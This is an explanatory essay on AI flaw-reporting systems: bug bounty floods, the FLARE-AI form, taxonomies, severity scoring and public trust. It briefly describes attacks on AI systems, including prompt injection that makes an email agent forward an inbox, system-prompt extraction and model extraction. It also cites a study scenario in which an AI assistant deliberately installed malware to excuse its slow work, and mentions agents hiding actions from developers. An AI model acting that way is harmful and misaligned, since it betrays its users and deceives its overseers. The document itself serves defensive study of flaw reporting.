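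These changes evidently did not help enough. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning how the software is built and distributed. According to Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google's cloud bounty may accept some of the excluded reports, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The announcement contains no figures, and "not valid" could mean false or too minor to qualify, though Google's complaint in March suggests that it was receiving both kinds of report.

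The curl project, which maintains a free data transfer tool with billions of installations, was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Its seven-person security team took between a few hours and several days to assess each one, as Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, and only a small fraction were valid. The pace then increased, and ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* mentions seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026. The project ended its bounty on 1 February.

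To the maintainers' surprise, false reports then almost disappeared while the total kept growing. By April the project was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) also reports what he calls an unscientific poll, in which people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trends. For several days in October, about ten reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week* (2026). That is roughly twenty times the rate of September 2025.

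False reports to curl probably stopped partly because curl stopped paying for them. Programmes that still paid were receiving many. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for OpenAI and other companies, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for similar reasons. But AI tools were also improving during those months, and people may approach a single well-known project more carefully than a platform with hundreds of clients. Nobody has separated the effect of payment from these other factors.

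The underlying problem is that finding a possible fault has become far cheaper than checking it. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security about an AI scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents each. Reviewing them, at half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, would cost $128,000, or about $36 each. The estimate comes from a security vendor, but even if it is several times too high, checking a finding still costs far more than producing it.

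Anyone could do the same with a chatbot by having another model question it continuously and submitting every bad answer. Those reports might be harder to assess than curl's, because a reviewer would often have to decide what the chatbot should have said.

### False, trivial and repeated reports

People who complain about floods tend to run three problems together, though each has a different remedy.

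| Problem | In software | In a chatbot | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | A crash that never happens, in a function that does not exist | A transcript of a conversation that never took place | Proof |
| True but trivial report | A coding mistake in code that never runs | A wrong capital city | A better definition |
| Duplicate | Several people run the same tool and send in the same fault | Five hundred people report the same wrong drug dose | Grouping reports by cause |

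One batch of reports to curl shows how much the proportions matter. The project had signed up for OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November 2026, the service sent it 45 reports at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
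| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Stenberg considers them high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Ordinary bugs made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. That share rose to 80% partly because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and now treated far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. The share of valid reports therefore depends on the criterion as well as the reporters. A company that tightens its rules can accurately report a larger share of invalid reports even if people send exactly the same ones.

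A better definition can help most with trivial reports. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes AI tools that try bizarre combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use the combination, or the error would occur every time, so any programmer would notice it immediately. Stenberg wants to reject more of these reports because the faults "do not actually hurt any users or existing applications".

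Developers could apply a similar test to a chatbot's mistakes. A wrong answer to a question that parents ask deserves more attention than a wrong answer to a puzzle that only a tester would write. But the test would work badly for attacks, because an attacker will use a bizarre prompt if it succeeds.

Reporters may also struggle to apply the definition. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, and that human reporters have the same trouble (*ignore the slop*, 2026). If reporters cannot apply a definition, they send the report anyway and staff have to apply it for them. The definition helps staff close trivial reports more quickly and consistently, but they still have to read them. To help reporters, curl's disclosure policy includes examples of problems that do not count as vulnerabilities, which are probably easier to use than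 an abstract definition.

A project is also not always free to choose its own definition. Curl's maintainers discussed dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities but decided against it, because the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process and somebody else would list any real one they refused. A developer that declares some failure of its chatbot out of scope usually faces no such appeal, so it can narrow its definition more easily. This is convenient for its staff but removes a useful check.

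Changing the definition does almost nothing to reduce false reports, because someone who invents a crash will claim that it meets whatever definition the programme uses. False reports also now take longer to dismiss. In his slides, Stenberg describes AI-written reports as polished and professional but often wrong about security, and says that higher-quality reports take more time to assess. The one-minute skim in the hypothetical example would be less accurate if every report looked equally convincing.

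Duplicates used to be fairly easy to recognise, but different people running similar AI tools now send in very detailed reports of the same fault. A definition cannot prevent duplicates, since reporters do not know what others have sent in privately. When the duplicates concern a chatbot's wrong answer, staff should group and count them before closing them, because the count helps show how common the error is.

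### What narrow criteria miss

Staff have to read every trivial report, but they do not see the serious failures that go unreported because the rules exclude them. Complaints about workload are therefore likely to push a programme's criteria towards being too narrow, even if missed failures are doing more damage than trivial reports.

Chen and colleagues provide the best figures on what developers would miss without human reports. They studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, and found that people reported 38.3% of them and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

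Chen and colleagues give two main explanations for the gap. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from those for other kinds of service. A monitor can easily detect that a service has stopped responding, but it has much more difficulty detecting what the researchers call invalid inference, in which the service returns a poor or inappropriate answer without reporting an error. Users often had to report these cases, which made up 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers examined in detail.

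People's reports were also less likely to be false alarms (about 6.6%, compared with 11.0% for monitors), but they took longer to deal with. Staff had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of the incidents that monitors detected, because a monitor's alert typically names the service that failed and often links to instructions for fixing it.

The "people" in this study include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and most of the severe incidents were slow services or failed deployments rather than harmful answers. The 38.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of a chatbot's dangerous answers that are discovered through the public. It also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Monitors have presumably improved since early 2024, but checking automatically whether a chatbot's answer is good is still difficult, because the program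 needs a standard for what a good answer would be.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that developers may be unable to detect some harms with diffuse effects without reports from the people affected. In the case of the woman who became ill over six months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, her sister might be the first to see what was happening. If the reporting form required her to name an attacker, quote a single bad answer or provide a prompt that reproduces the problem, she would be unable to complete it.

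Criteria can also miss new kinds of failure, because people usually write them with familiar failures in mind. Sidhu and colleagues observe that if someone had designed incident categories around the AI methods used before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most current incidents would fall under "other". A database with an "other" category still records these incidents, but a bounty with a closed list of accepted failures does not, so its managers may not learn that the list is out of date.

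Programmes can estimate what they miss by reviewing a random sample of the reports they reject. In the invented example, the narrow rule rejects 9,742 reports, of which 40 are important, and leaves staff with time for 742 more reviews. If they reviewed 742 of the rejected reports at random, they would expect to find about three important ones. The estimate would be imprecise, because finding three would be consistent with anything from about eight to 115 important reports among all those rejected. But reading the three might reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to include. The sample would miss any failures that people decided not to report after reading the rules.

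### Who pays for each remedy

Most remedies for a flood of trivial reports move the work or the cost to someone else, often someone with more to lose than the people sending those reports.

Researchers bear the loss when programmes cut rewards. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found some rewards for faults in Google's Chrome browser to be a tenth of what they had been, and that Google is phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. A complete attack on Chrome can still earn up to $250,000, and Google expects to pay out more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025. This seems a sensible response when AI has made minor faults easy to find, though it is harsher on researchers who still look for them by hand. Curl's experience also suggests that lower rewards may do little to reduce the number of reports, since its busiest months came after it had stopped paying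 for them.

A programme could instead require a deposit with each report and keep it if the report is invalid. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000, and someone uses an AI tool to write reports for ten cents each, of which 1% are valid. The average profit is $9.90 per report, so the sender has reason to submit as many as possible. A deposit of slightly more than $10 would make this unprofitable. It would barely affect a skilled researcher with a success rate of 15%, who would lose about $8.50 in deposits for every $150 earned.

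Deposits would be a mistake for failures that ordinary users encounter. A mother who reports a wrong dose expects no reward, so even a $10 deposit is likely to deter her. A developer that keeps the deposits would also have a reason to call reports invalid.

Reputation systems favour people whose earlier reports were good. A programme might read their reports first, or invite them to a private scheme with better terms. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026. Ranking people this way is reasonable for professional researchers who submit dozens of reports a year. It would have been a poor way to judge Dustin Farley, the newcomer who won several bounties at DEF CON. It also disadvantages people who will only ever report one chatbot failure, even though they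 may be the best witnesses to it.

Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals for changes to its code, whether or not they use AI. A similar limit on failure reports would stop anyone from sending thousands from one account, but a determined person could open more accounts. It would also slow down a researcher who had found five separate faults.

Proof requirements are a better defence against false reports. In March, Google began asking for what it called "higher-quality proof" for certain tiers (CSO Online, 2026). Examples include a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz (an automated testing service) or a fix that the project has already accepted. The second option moves the first review from Google's triage staff to the software's maintainers.

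However, AI has changed who finds proof requirements difficult. Stenberg writes that producing a working demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job but now takes only "a prompt or two". If a programme required 20 runs of a chatbot failure, an automated reporter could do them for a few cents, while a frightened parent with one transcript might give up. A proof requirement can therefore exclude the people whose reports come from real use. It also cannot reliably exclude trivial reports, because trivial faults are often easy to demonstrate. Developers can avoid some of this trouble by checking their own logs, with the user's permission, instead of asking for proof that the conversation took place.

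Automated triage puts most of the burden on the developer, which is probably best able to bear it. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies already monitor conversations in layers. Fast filters screen everything, slower and more thorough classifiers examine what the filters flag, and staff periodically review the logs for failures that the filters missed. A company could process incoming reports in much the same way, which would provide the low-effort early sorting that the broad rule needs.

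A model that screens reports may make the same mistake every time. Suppose five people report the same kind of failure, and five reviewers working independently each have a 50% chance of dismissing it. The chance that all five dismiss it is about 3%. If one model handles all five reports and always treats that kind of failure the same way, the chance is 50%. Because AI tools rate severity poorly, a company should have people check a random sample of the reports its model rejects. It should also send any recurring complaint to a person, however trivial the model rates it.

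Since 26 October 2026, curl has kept only high and critical vulnerabilities private and asked people to report anything less serious in its public issue tracker. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below the high level. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, maintainers label each new public report for assessment, and anyone may comment before the maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability. They can reconsider a rejected report if someone makes a convincing argument. Stenberg is not worried that people will post critical faults in public by mistake, because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

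Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before, although he hopes that more people will share the work. Users of curl face some added risk, since attackers can read about minor faults before the maintainers fix them. AI developers would find it harder to make reports public, because many transcripts contain private information and a published jailbreak that works would help people misuse the model. They could still publish short descriptions of known failures, so that people could check whether somebody had already reported theirs.

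The most promising remedy is to use different criteria for accepting a report and for paying for it. A developer could accept a report of any failure, as Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI does, but pay only for those that meet strict rules on proof, novelty and severity. Deposits and limits would then apply only to people who want money, so the mother with one transcript could send it without paying a deposit. People quickly mass-produce whatever earns a reward, as the judges at DEF CON saw when they briefly paid $50 for single jailbreaks.

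This would not have helped curl, which pays nothing for reports and is flooded with them anyway. Its few maintainers cannot hire people to read the reports, some of which come from companies with far more money than they have. NASA's staff read about 400 aviation reports for every safety alert they issue, and a large AI developer with hundreds of millions of users can afford to pay people to do the same.

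## How forms and categories shape the quality of reports

Staff can do little with a report that says only "your chatbot gave me a dangerous answer". They need to know which system gave the answer, how to reproduce it and who it could hurt, and the report has to reach someone who can change the system.

A model's name may not be enough to identify the system that failed. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, some with an extended thinking mode, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products, such as Cursor. A failure may occur in only one of these combinations. Yet Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

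Reporters also often fail to explain the impact. According to Google's *What is a security vulnerability?*, a guide for bug hunters, people who use automated scanners often paste in a general description of a type of vulnerability instead of describing an attack. The reader learns why that type of vulnerability can be dangerous, but not what an attacker could do with the one reported.

### Twelve forms compared

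Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies, incident databases and the OECD. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found.

The table shows seven of the twelve. Where it gives a range, the number of fields depends on the reporter's earlier answers.

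| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic, vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD (proposed) | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE, attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | 19 |

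A shorter form can give the recipient more kinds of information than a longer one. OpenAI's security form has half as many fields as its content form but covers more kinds of information, and the OECD's form, with 29 fields, covers slightly more than MITRE's, with 53.

Required fields probably deter more people than optional ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people complete a short form and 40 of them give enough detail for staff to reproduce the failure. If a long form with required fields raises that share to 90% but only 30 people finish it, the developer gets 27 usable reports instead of 40.

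Only three of the twelve systems let people report anonymously. Anonymity protects employees who fear retaliation, but it prevents recipients from asking follow-up questions. Recipients said it was critical to know whether a reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only Google and CERT/CC asked about this on their forms. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess or send even as evidence.

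The systems also differed in what they accepted and how they classified it. Google defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three for its bounty, and a single problem could fall under more than one of OpenAI's forms. The AI Incident Database used an existing list of harms, while the OECD and AIAAIC each wrote their own.

These differences matter most when a flaw affects several companies' models. Filling in the forms for a dozen organisations might take a researcher a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

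### One report for several recipients

In Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), researchers called for a standard flaw report and a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released on 1 July 2026, is a free, open-source attempt at both. It accepts reports of any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident in any company's system, and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

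1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The answers to the first two questions sort the remaining reports into four types.

| | Someone could misuse it | Nobody could misuse it |
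|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The form then shows only the questions relevant to that type. It requires six fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the impact and the date. Contact details are optional, and reporters can fill in up to 30 fields in total.

In a hypothetical case, a father tells a pharmacy chain's chatbot that his feverish daughter weighs 40 pounds, and it recommends an adult dose of a painkiller. He checks the packet, gives her the right amount and then opens FLARE-AI.

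He answers no to all three questions, so the form classifies his report as a hazard. The form has no separate type for a near miss. When identifying the system, he can name the pharmacy but not the company whose model it uses, so he selects "unknown". Security researchers had asked for this option, though they did not want the design to encourage its use.

Next he selects physical harm and rates its severity separately for an individual and for society. He describes what happened and, under the optional steps to reproduce it, adds that the chatbot gives the correct dose if he enters 18 kilograms instead. That is probably the most useful line in the report, because it suggests that the chatbot mishandles pounds. He attaches a screenshot with a caption.

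At the last step, he downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on his answers. It would have selected the developer if he had named the model, but he didn't, so he has to guess.

A security bounty would probably reject the report, but the AI Incident Database might accept it as a near miss. If he sends it to CERT/CC, it goes into VINCE, the centre's system for coordinating vulnerability reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if disclosure seems warranted, arrange it with all the affected companies. That would help if other pharmacies' chatbots made the same mistake, but it is unclear whether CERT/CC would take up a report of a wrong dose that nobody could exploit. FLARE-AI makes it easier to send a report but cannot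 oblige anyone to act on it.

People can also fill in a well-designed form badly. Longpre and colleagues publish an example report in which a researcher extracts part of the inner workings of OpenAI's models with carefully chosen queries. The form records that real-world harm has already occurred, but the description mentions no victim or loss. The system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives detailed results only for two older models, ada and babbage. Anyone sorting reports by these fields alone could easily misfile this one.

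Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future research. They tested whether security researchers could use the form, and fixed the confusing terms and missing options they found, but did not test whether recipients got better reports. At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It could also add to recipients' work, because a trivial report sent to ten organisations may take up ten people's time.

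### Sorting by cause and by harm

The two main ways to sort failures are by cause and by harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe two widely used schemes of each kind. The last column of the table shows how each scheme might classify the invented cases in Mata's brief.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Categories | Mata's brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Cause | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure, each marked "known" or "potential" | A language model used for legal research; invented content |
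| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Who or what caused it, whether it was intended, and when it happened | The AI system, unintentionally, after release |
| CSET's AI Harm Framework | Harm | Tangible or intangible, and whether the harm has occurred | Tangible, because Avianca's lawyers lost time and money |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Harm | Seven domains with 24 subdomains | Misinformation, or possibly overreliance on AI |

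Both entries in the last cell are reasonable, since one editor might think the main problem was the false cases and another might think it was Schwartz's trust in them. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because its founders expected such disagreements, but none has been applied to every entry.

A shared set of categories would make it much easier to count failures across companies and countries. If one database has one category for "psychological harm" and another separates harassment from addiction, a researcher can combine the second database's categories to match the first, but cannot split the first database's category without rereading each record.

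It would be a mistake to make everyone use the same set of categories. An engineer deciding what to repair needs to know the cause, while a health regulator mostly needs to know the harm. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between differing sets of categories and conflicting definitions of an incident. Conflicting definitions cause trouble because a definition determines what a company must report, and governments will eventually have to reconcile them. Several sets of categories can coexist because they describe different aspects of the same event.

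Organisations could share the basic facts, such as the model, the version, the date and whether anyone was hurt, and then each add their own categories. FLARE-AI works somewhat like this. It takes its flaw categories from OWASP, a security organisation, and its harm categories from AIAAIC, and it can convert reports into the formats that some recipients use.

Reporters can usually describe the harm well, but not its cause. The father knows that the dose was dangerous for his daughter, but he can't know whether the error came from the training data, the pharmacy's instructions or a faulty calculation. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that reporters could answer such questions about closed systems, and suggested making the questions optional. The European Commission's form for serious incidents handles this sensibly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it initially requires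 only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report.

### Severity scores borrowed from software

Security teams commonly rate a vulnerability from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In version 3.1, the score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the fault with the damage to three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The damage part starts from this formula:

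1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is scored 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If all three are zero, the total score is zero, no matter how easily the fault occurs.

This works well enough when a hidden instruction makes an email agent forward someone's inbox. The loss of confidentiality is high, so the fault scores 7.5, or 6.5 if the victim has to do something first, such as asking the agent to read a web page. The wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot, however, scores 0, because the chatbot reveals no secrets, alters no records and stays online. Counting the false answer as a small loss of integrity would raise the score to 4.3, but the score would then depend on what "integrity" means and hardly at all on the danger to the child.

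Longpre and colleagues use CVSS only for conventional security faults, such as prompt injection and model theft. For everything else, FLARE-AI has separate ratings for individuals and society. Academics requested these because some failures look minor in one conversation but do great damage across millions. Slightly biased salary advice, for example, would get a low rating for the individual and a high one for society. However, a single user may not know enough to give the second rating. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that facts such as the number of people harmed may be better made optional or left for a later report.

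The research organisation Transluce also treats security separately in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers the flaws it finds in AI systems. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, useful to malicious actors and feasible to fix in a specific way. Most of the problems it assesses in models' behaviour do not qualify, and it calls these behavioural flaws.

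Other organisations have rewritten the security scale with examples from AI, as Microsoft did with its severity grades. *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide from HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, recommends concrete examples so that staff grade consistently. Its own examples show that this is hard, because someone who extracts a system prompt could claim either of two grades. The guide rates an assistant that reveals "hidden system prompts" as High, with a suggested bounty of $5,000, and a leak of non-sensitive information such as the model's "original conditioning prompt(s)" as Low, at $500.

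For safety problems, HackerOne suggests "flags" with a fixed price for each level of severity. For example, a company that does not want its image generator to show blood might pay $250 for a prompt that makes it do so. This avoids arguments about severity, because the company sets the price before anyone submits a report.

### Do clearer rules bring better reports?

There is little direct evidence that clear rules and a good form raise the share of valid reports, though it seems obvious that they should. The closest study is *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which collected the rules of 111 bounty programmes on HackerOne in January 2016. It had enough data on 54 of these programmes to estimate how the rules related to the number of bugs that companies resolved.

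Programmes with longer rules had resolved more bugs, about 18 for every 100 extra words. This figure fell to 9 after the researchers controlled for bounty size, programme age and the popularity of the company's website, and to about 1, which is indistinguishable from zero, after they also controlled for particular clauses. Programmes that stated what happens to duplicate reports had resolved about 47 more bugs than others, and those with a clause on publishing findings had resolved about 60 more. The average set of rules required some college education to read, but programmes with easier rules had not tended to resolve more bugs.

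These results fit the idea that specific answers to reporters' questions matter more than length. However, a busy programme might add a clause on duplicates because it already receives many, so the clause could be a result of its success. The study also counted resolved bugs but not invalid reports, so it can't show whether clear rules raise the share of reports that are valid.

Research on templates also does not address the validity of reports. *An empirical analysis of issue templates on GitHub* examined 1.9 million bug reports and requests from 100 large software projects. Projects with a template resolved these faster and with less discussion. Structured forms were also associated with fewer reopened cases. But other researchers who compared projects before and after they adopted templates found that people submitted less and that cases took longer to resolve. Templates may therefore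 save some back-and-forth, but it is unclear whether they speed up repairs.

Experiments with AI models that judge reports suggest that stated criteria help. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models some of the 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, 1,400 of which were invalid, and asked which ones reviewers had accepted. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time but recognised only 28% of the invalid reports. Accepting every report would have been right 86% of the time. When the researchers gave models a list of reasons why reviewers reject reports about leaked information, the models' judgements became more consistent and less inclined towards acceptance.

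If a list of reasons for rejection helps a model, it might also help a person check a draft before sending it. This is a guess, since the study tested the list only on models and for one type of vulnerability. Public reports are also an unusual sample, since about 14% of these were invalid, compared with the 35% to 55% that Laszka and colleagues cite across bounty platforms.

An "invalid" verdict also partly reflects who sent the report. When Zheng and colleagues compared very similar reports that had received different verdicts, reporters with better reputations tended to have received the more favourable ones. A programme's share of valid reports could therefore rise because it attracted more well-known researchers, even if the reports were no better.

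Rewards can also affect the quality of reports. In July 2024 Google raised its top bounties by up to 200%. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that Google then received more high-value bugs, partly because experienced researchers focused more on them and partly because a few very productive newcomers joined. A company that rewrote its rules and raised its rewards in the same month might wrongly credit the rules for any improvement in reports.

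A developer with many reporters could settle much of this by showing each reporter one of two forms at random. It would need about 900 reports on each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of valid reports from 15% to 20%. Google received far fewer reports than that in the first year of its AI bounty, but a popular chatbot's feedback page could easily collect enough.

The developer should compare the number of valid reports as well as their share of the total. If the old form brings in 1,000 reports, 150 of them valid, and the new one brings in 300, 90 of them valid, the share doubles from 15% to 30%. But the developer receives 60 fewer valid reports, possibly because the people who would have sent them gave up partway through the form.

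### Reporting only what the form names

A detailed form may lead people to report only the failures it lists. The father might see a menu with "prompt injection", "data leak" and "harmful content", find nothing about wrong doses and close the page. The developer may then never learn what the menu is missing, as with a bounty's closed list.

Google's experience suggests that the risk is real for professionals, since its researchers moved towards whatever paid more. But they were responding to money and could choose what to look for. The father was not looking for a failure, so a list could not redirect him, though he might conclude from it that nobody wants his report.

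FLARE-AI deals with part of this problem by accepting everything and by combining most menus with a text box, but one of its design changes may make the problem worse. Longpre and colleagues originally asked about categories of impact at the end of the form, then moved the question ahead of the detailed description so that it would guide what people wrote. A father who has just ticked "physical harm" may describe the danger to his daughter more clearly, but he may also leave out an odd detail that fits no category, such as the chatbot insisting that a pharmacist had approved the dose.

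It would be safer to ask first, in plain words, what happened and what the person expected, and then offer categories, including "none of these". The order matters less for a security researcher, who already knows the categories. Staff could read the "none of these" reports together every month and add a category when the same complaint keeps appearing. They would have to keep the original descriptions to count earlier cases under the new category.

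## What definitions of failure lead the public to expect

Most chatbot users will never report a failure, but they may still hear what kinds of reports the developer asks for, pays for or refuses to consider. This could affect what they expect of an *aligned* AI system, meaning one that behaves as its makers and users intend. If developers ask for reports of leaked data but not of invented court cases, users might conclude that an aligned chatbot never leaks data but may well invent a case.

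The claim that lists of reportable failures shape expectations has three steps:

1. A published list shows which behaviours the developer regards as wrong.
2. Readers assume that unlisted behaviour is accepted, or that listed behaviour is rare and fixable.
3. Their trust in AI and their demands on developers change accordingly.

A behaviour specification shows what its developer regards as wrong, because that is its purpose. The scope of a bug bounty is a much poorer guide to this. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because its staff struggle to recognise duplicates, a reason unrelated to whether jailbreaks are acceptable. Legal lists can mislead in the same way. California does not class a suicide that a chatbot encouraged as a critical safety incident, but that hardly means its legislators find it acceptable.

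### What readers infer from an omission

Readers may not know why a failure is missing from a list. The closest evidence on how they interpret an omission comes from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. One group saw warnings on six of the twelve false headlines, and the other saw none. People were somewhat less inclined to believe a headline with a warning, but the group that saw warnings also rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than the other group did.

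This inference can be rational. Suppose a reader believes that half of all headlines are false, and that fact-checkers have checked a fifth of them without mistakes. Out of 100 headlines, ten would carry a warning, and 50 of the other 90 (56%) would be true. If the reader believes instead that fact-checkers have checked four-fifths of the headlines, 40 would carry a warning, and 50 of the other 60 (83%) would be true.

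By the same reasoning, readers should infer more from an omission in a long, careful behaviour specification than from one in a short bounty page. So a developer that adds failures to its list may make the remaining omissions look more deliberate.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The effect appeared again, but it disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, because people could then tell that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. A developer could similarly state, for each failure it excludes, whether it considers the behaviour acceptable or deals with it elsewhere. A general explanation of the list might not be enough, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted after participants had heard how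 the labelling policy worked.

Labels on AI-generated images can have a similar side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which such labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

It is unclear how far these results apply to lists of failures, because a headline is true or false whatever the reader thinks, while readers can decide for themselves whether a chatbot's behaviour is acceptable and have their own experience of chatbots. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States using 24 scenarios based on real incidents, most of them about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in a chatbot's output, such as hallucination,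 but often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices, such as how they collect and use data.

People know about hallucination even though most bounties exclude it. A list of reportable failures probably has more influence on what people expect about failures they cannot see themselves, such as an agent hiding its actions from its developer.

None of these studies tested whether people assume that listed failures are rare and fixable. People could just as easily assume the opposite. One reader might take a bounty for prompt injections as a sign that the developer has the problem under control, while another might conclude that the developer cannot solve it without help.

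### How news of failures changes trust

There is better evidence that learning about failures changes people's trust, though the experiments used news stories, warnings and incident reports instead of lists of what to report.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but a sample of technology experts showed a similar one.

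When Longoni and colleagues told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the difference disappeared. This suggests that people were generalising from one algorithm to another because they saw them as much the same, rather than simply expecting more mistakes from algorithms.

People also generalise from one assistant's deliberate misconduct to other assistants. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described to participants an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, this worsened opinions of chatbot assistants in general if the culprit was a chatbot, and of human assistants if it was a human. In the second, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. The AI's misconduct still worsened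 opinions of AIs in general, but the human's did not affect opinions of humans in general.

If one company's failure damages trust in every company's products, a developer that publishes its failures also reduces trust in its rivals' products. A developer that stays silent is still harmed when others publish, but avoids adding to the damage. This seems a good reason to apply reporting rules to the whole industry, since honest companies would otherwise compete with silent ones.

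The amount of detail in published reports also affects public trust. In the United States, anyone can report a medical problem that followed a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an open database. In *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used*, Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016) gave all participants an official information sheet about the HPV vaccine. Some also saw summary figures from the database, and others saw the full reports of serious events. Compared with the sheet alone, the summary slightly increased trust in the Centers for Disease Control, the agency that recommends vaccines, while the full reports reduced it. According to Infection Control Today, people became less willing to vaccinate even though most thought the vaccine had caused few or none of the deaths they read about.

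Entries in the AI Incident Database are more like the full reports than the summary, so they may frighten people more than the evidence justifies. The comparison is limited, though, because distrust of the HPV vaccine is mostly a mistake, whereas some distrust of a chatbot's legal advice is sensible. People's trust should match how reliable the system is, so a fall in trust can be an improvement.

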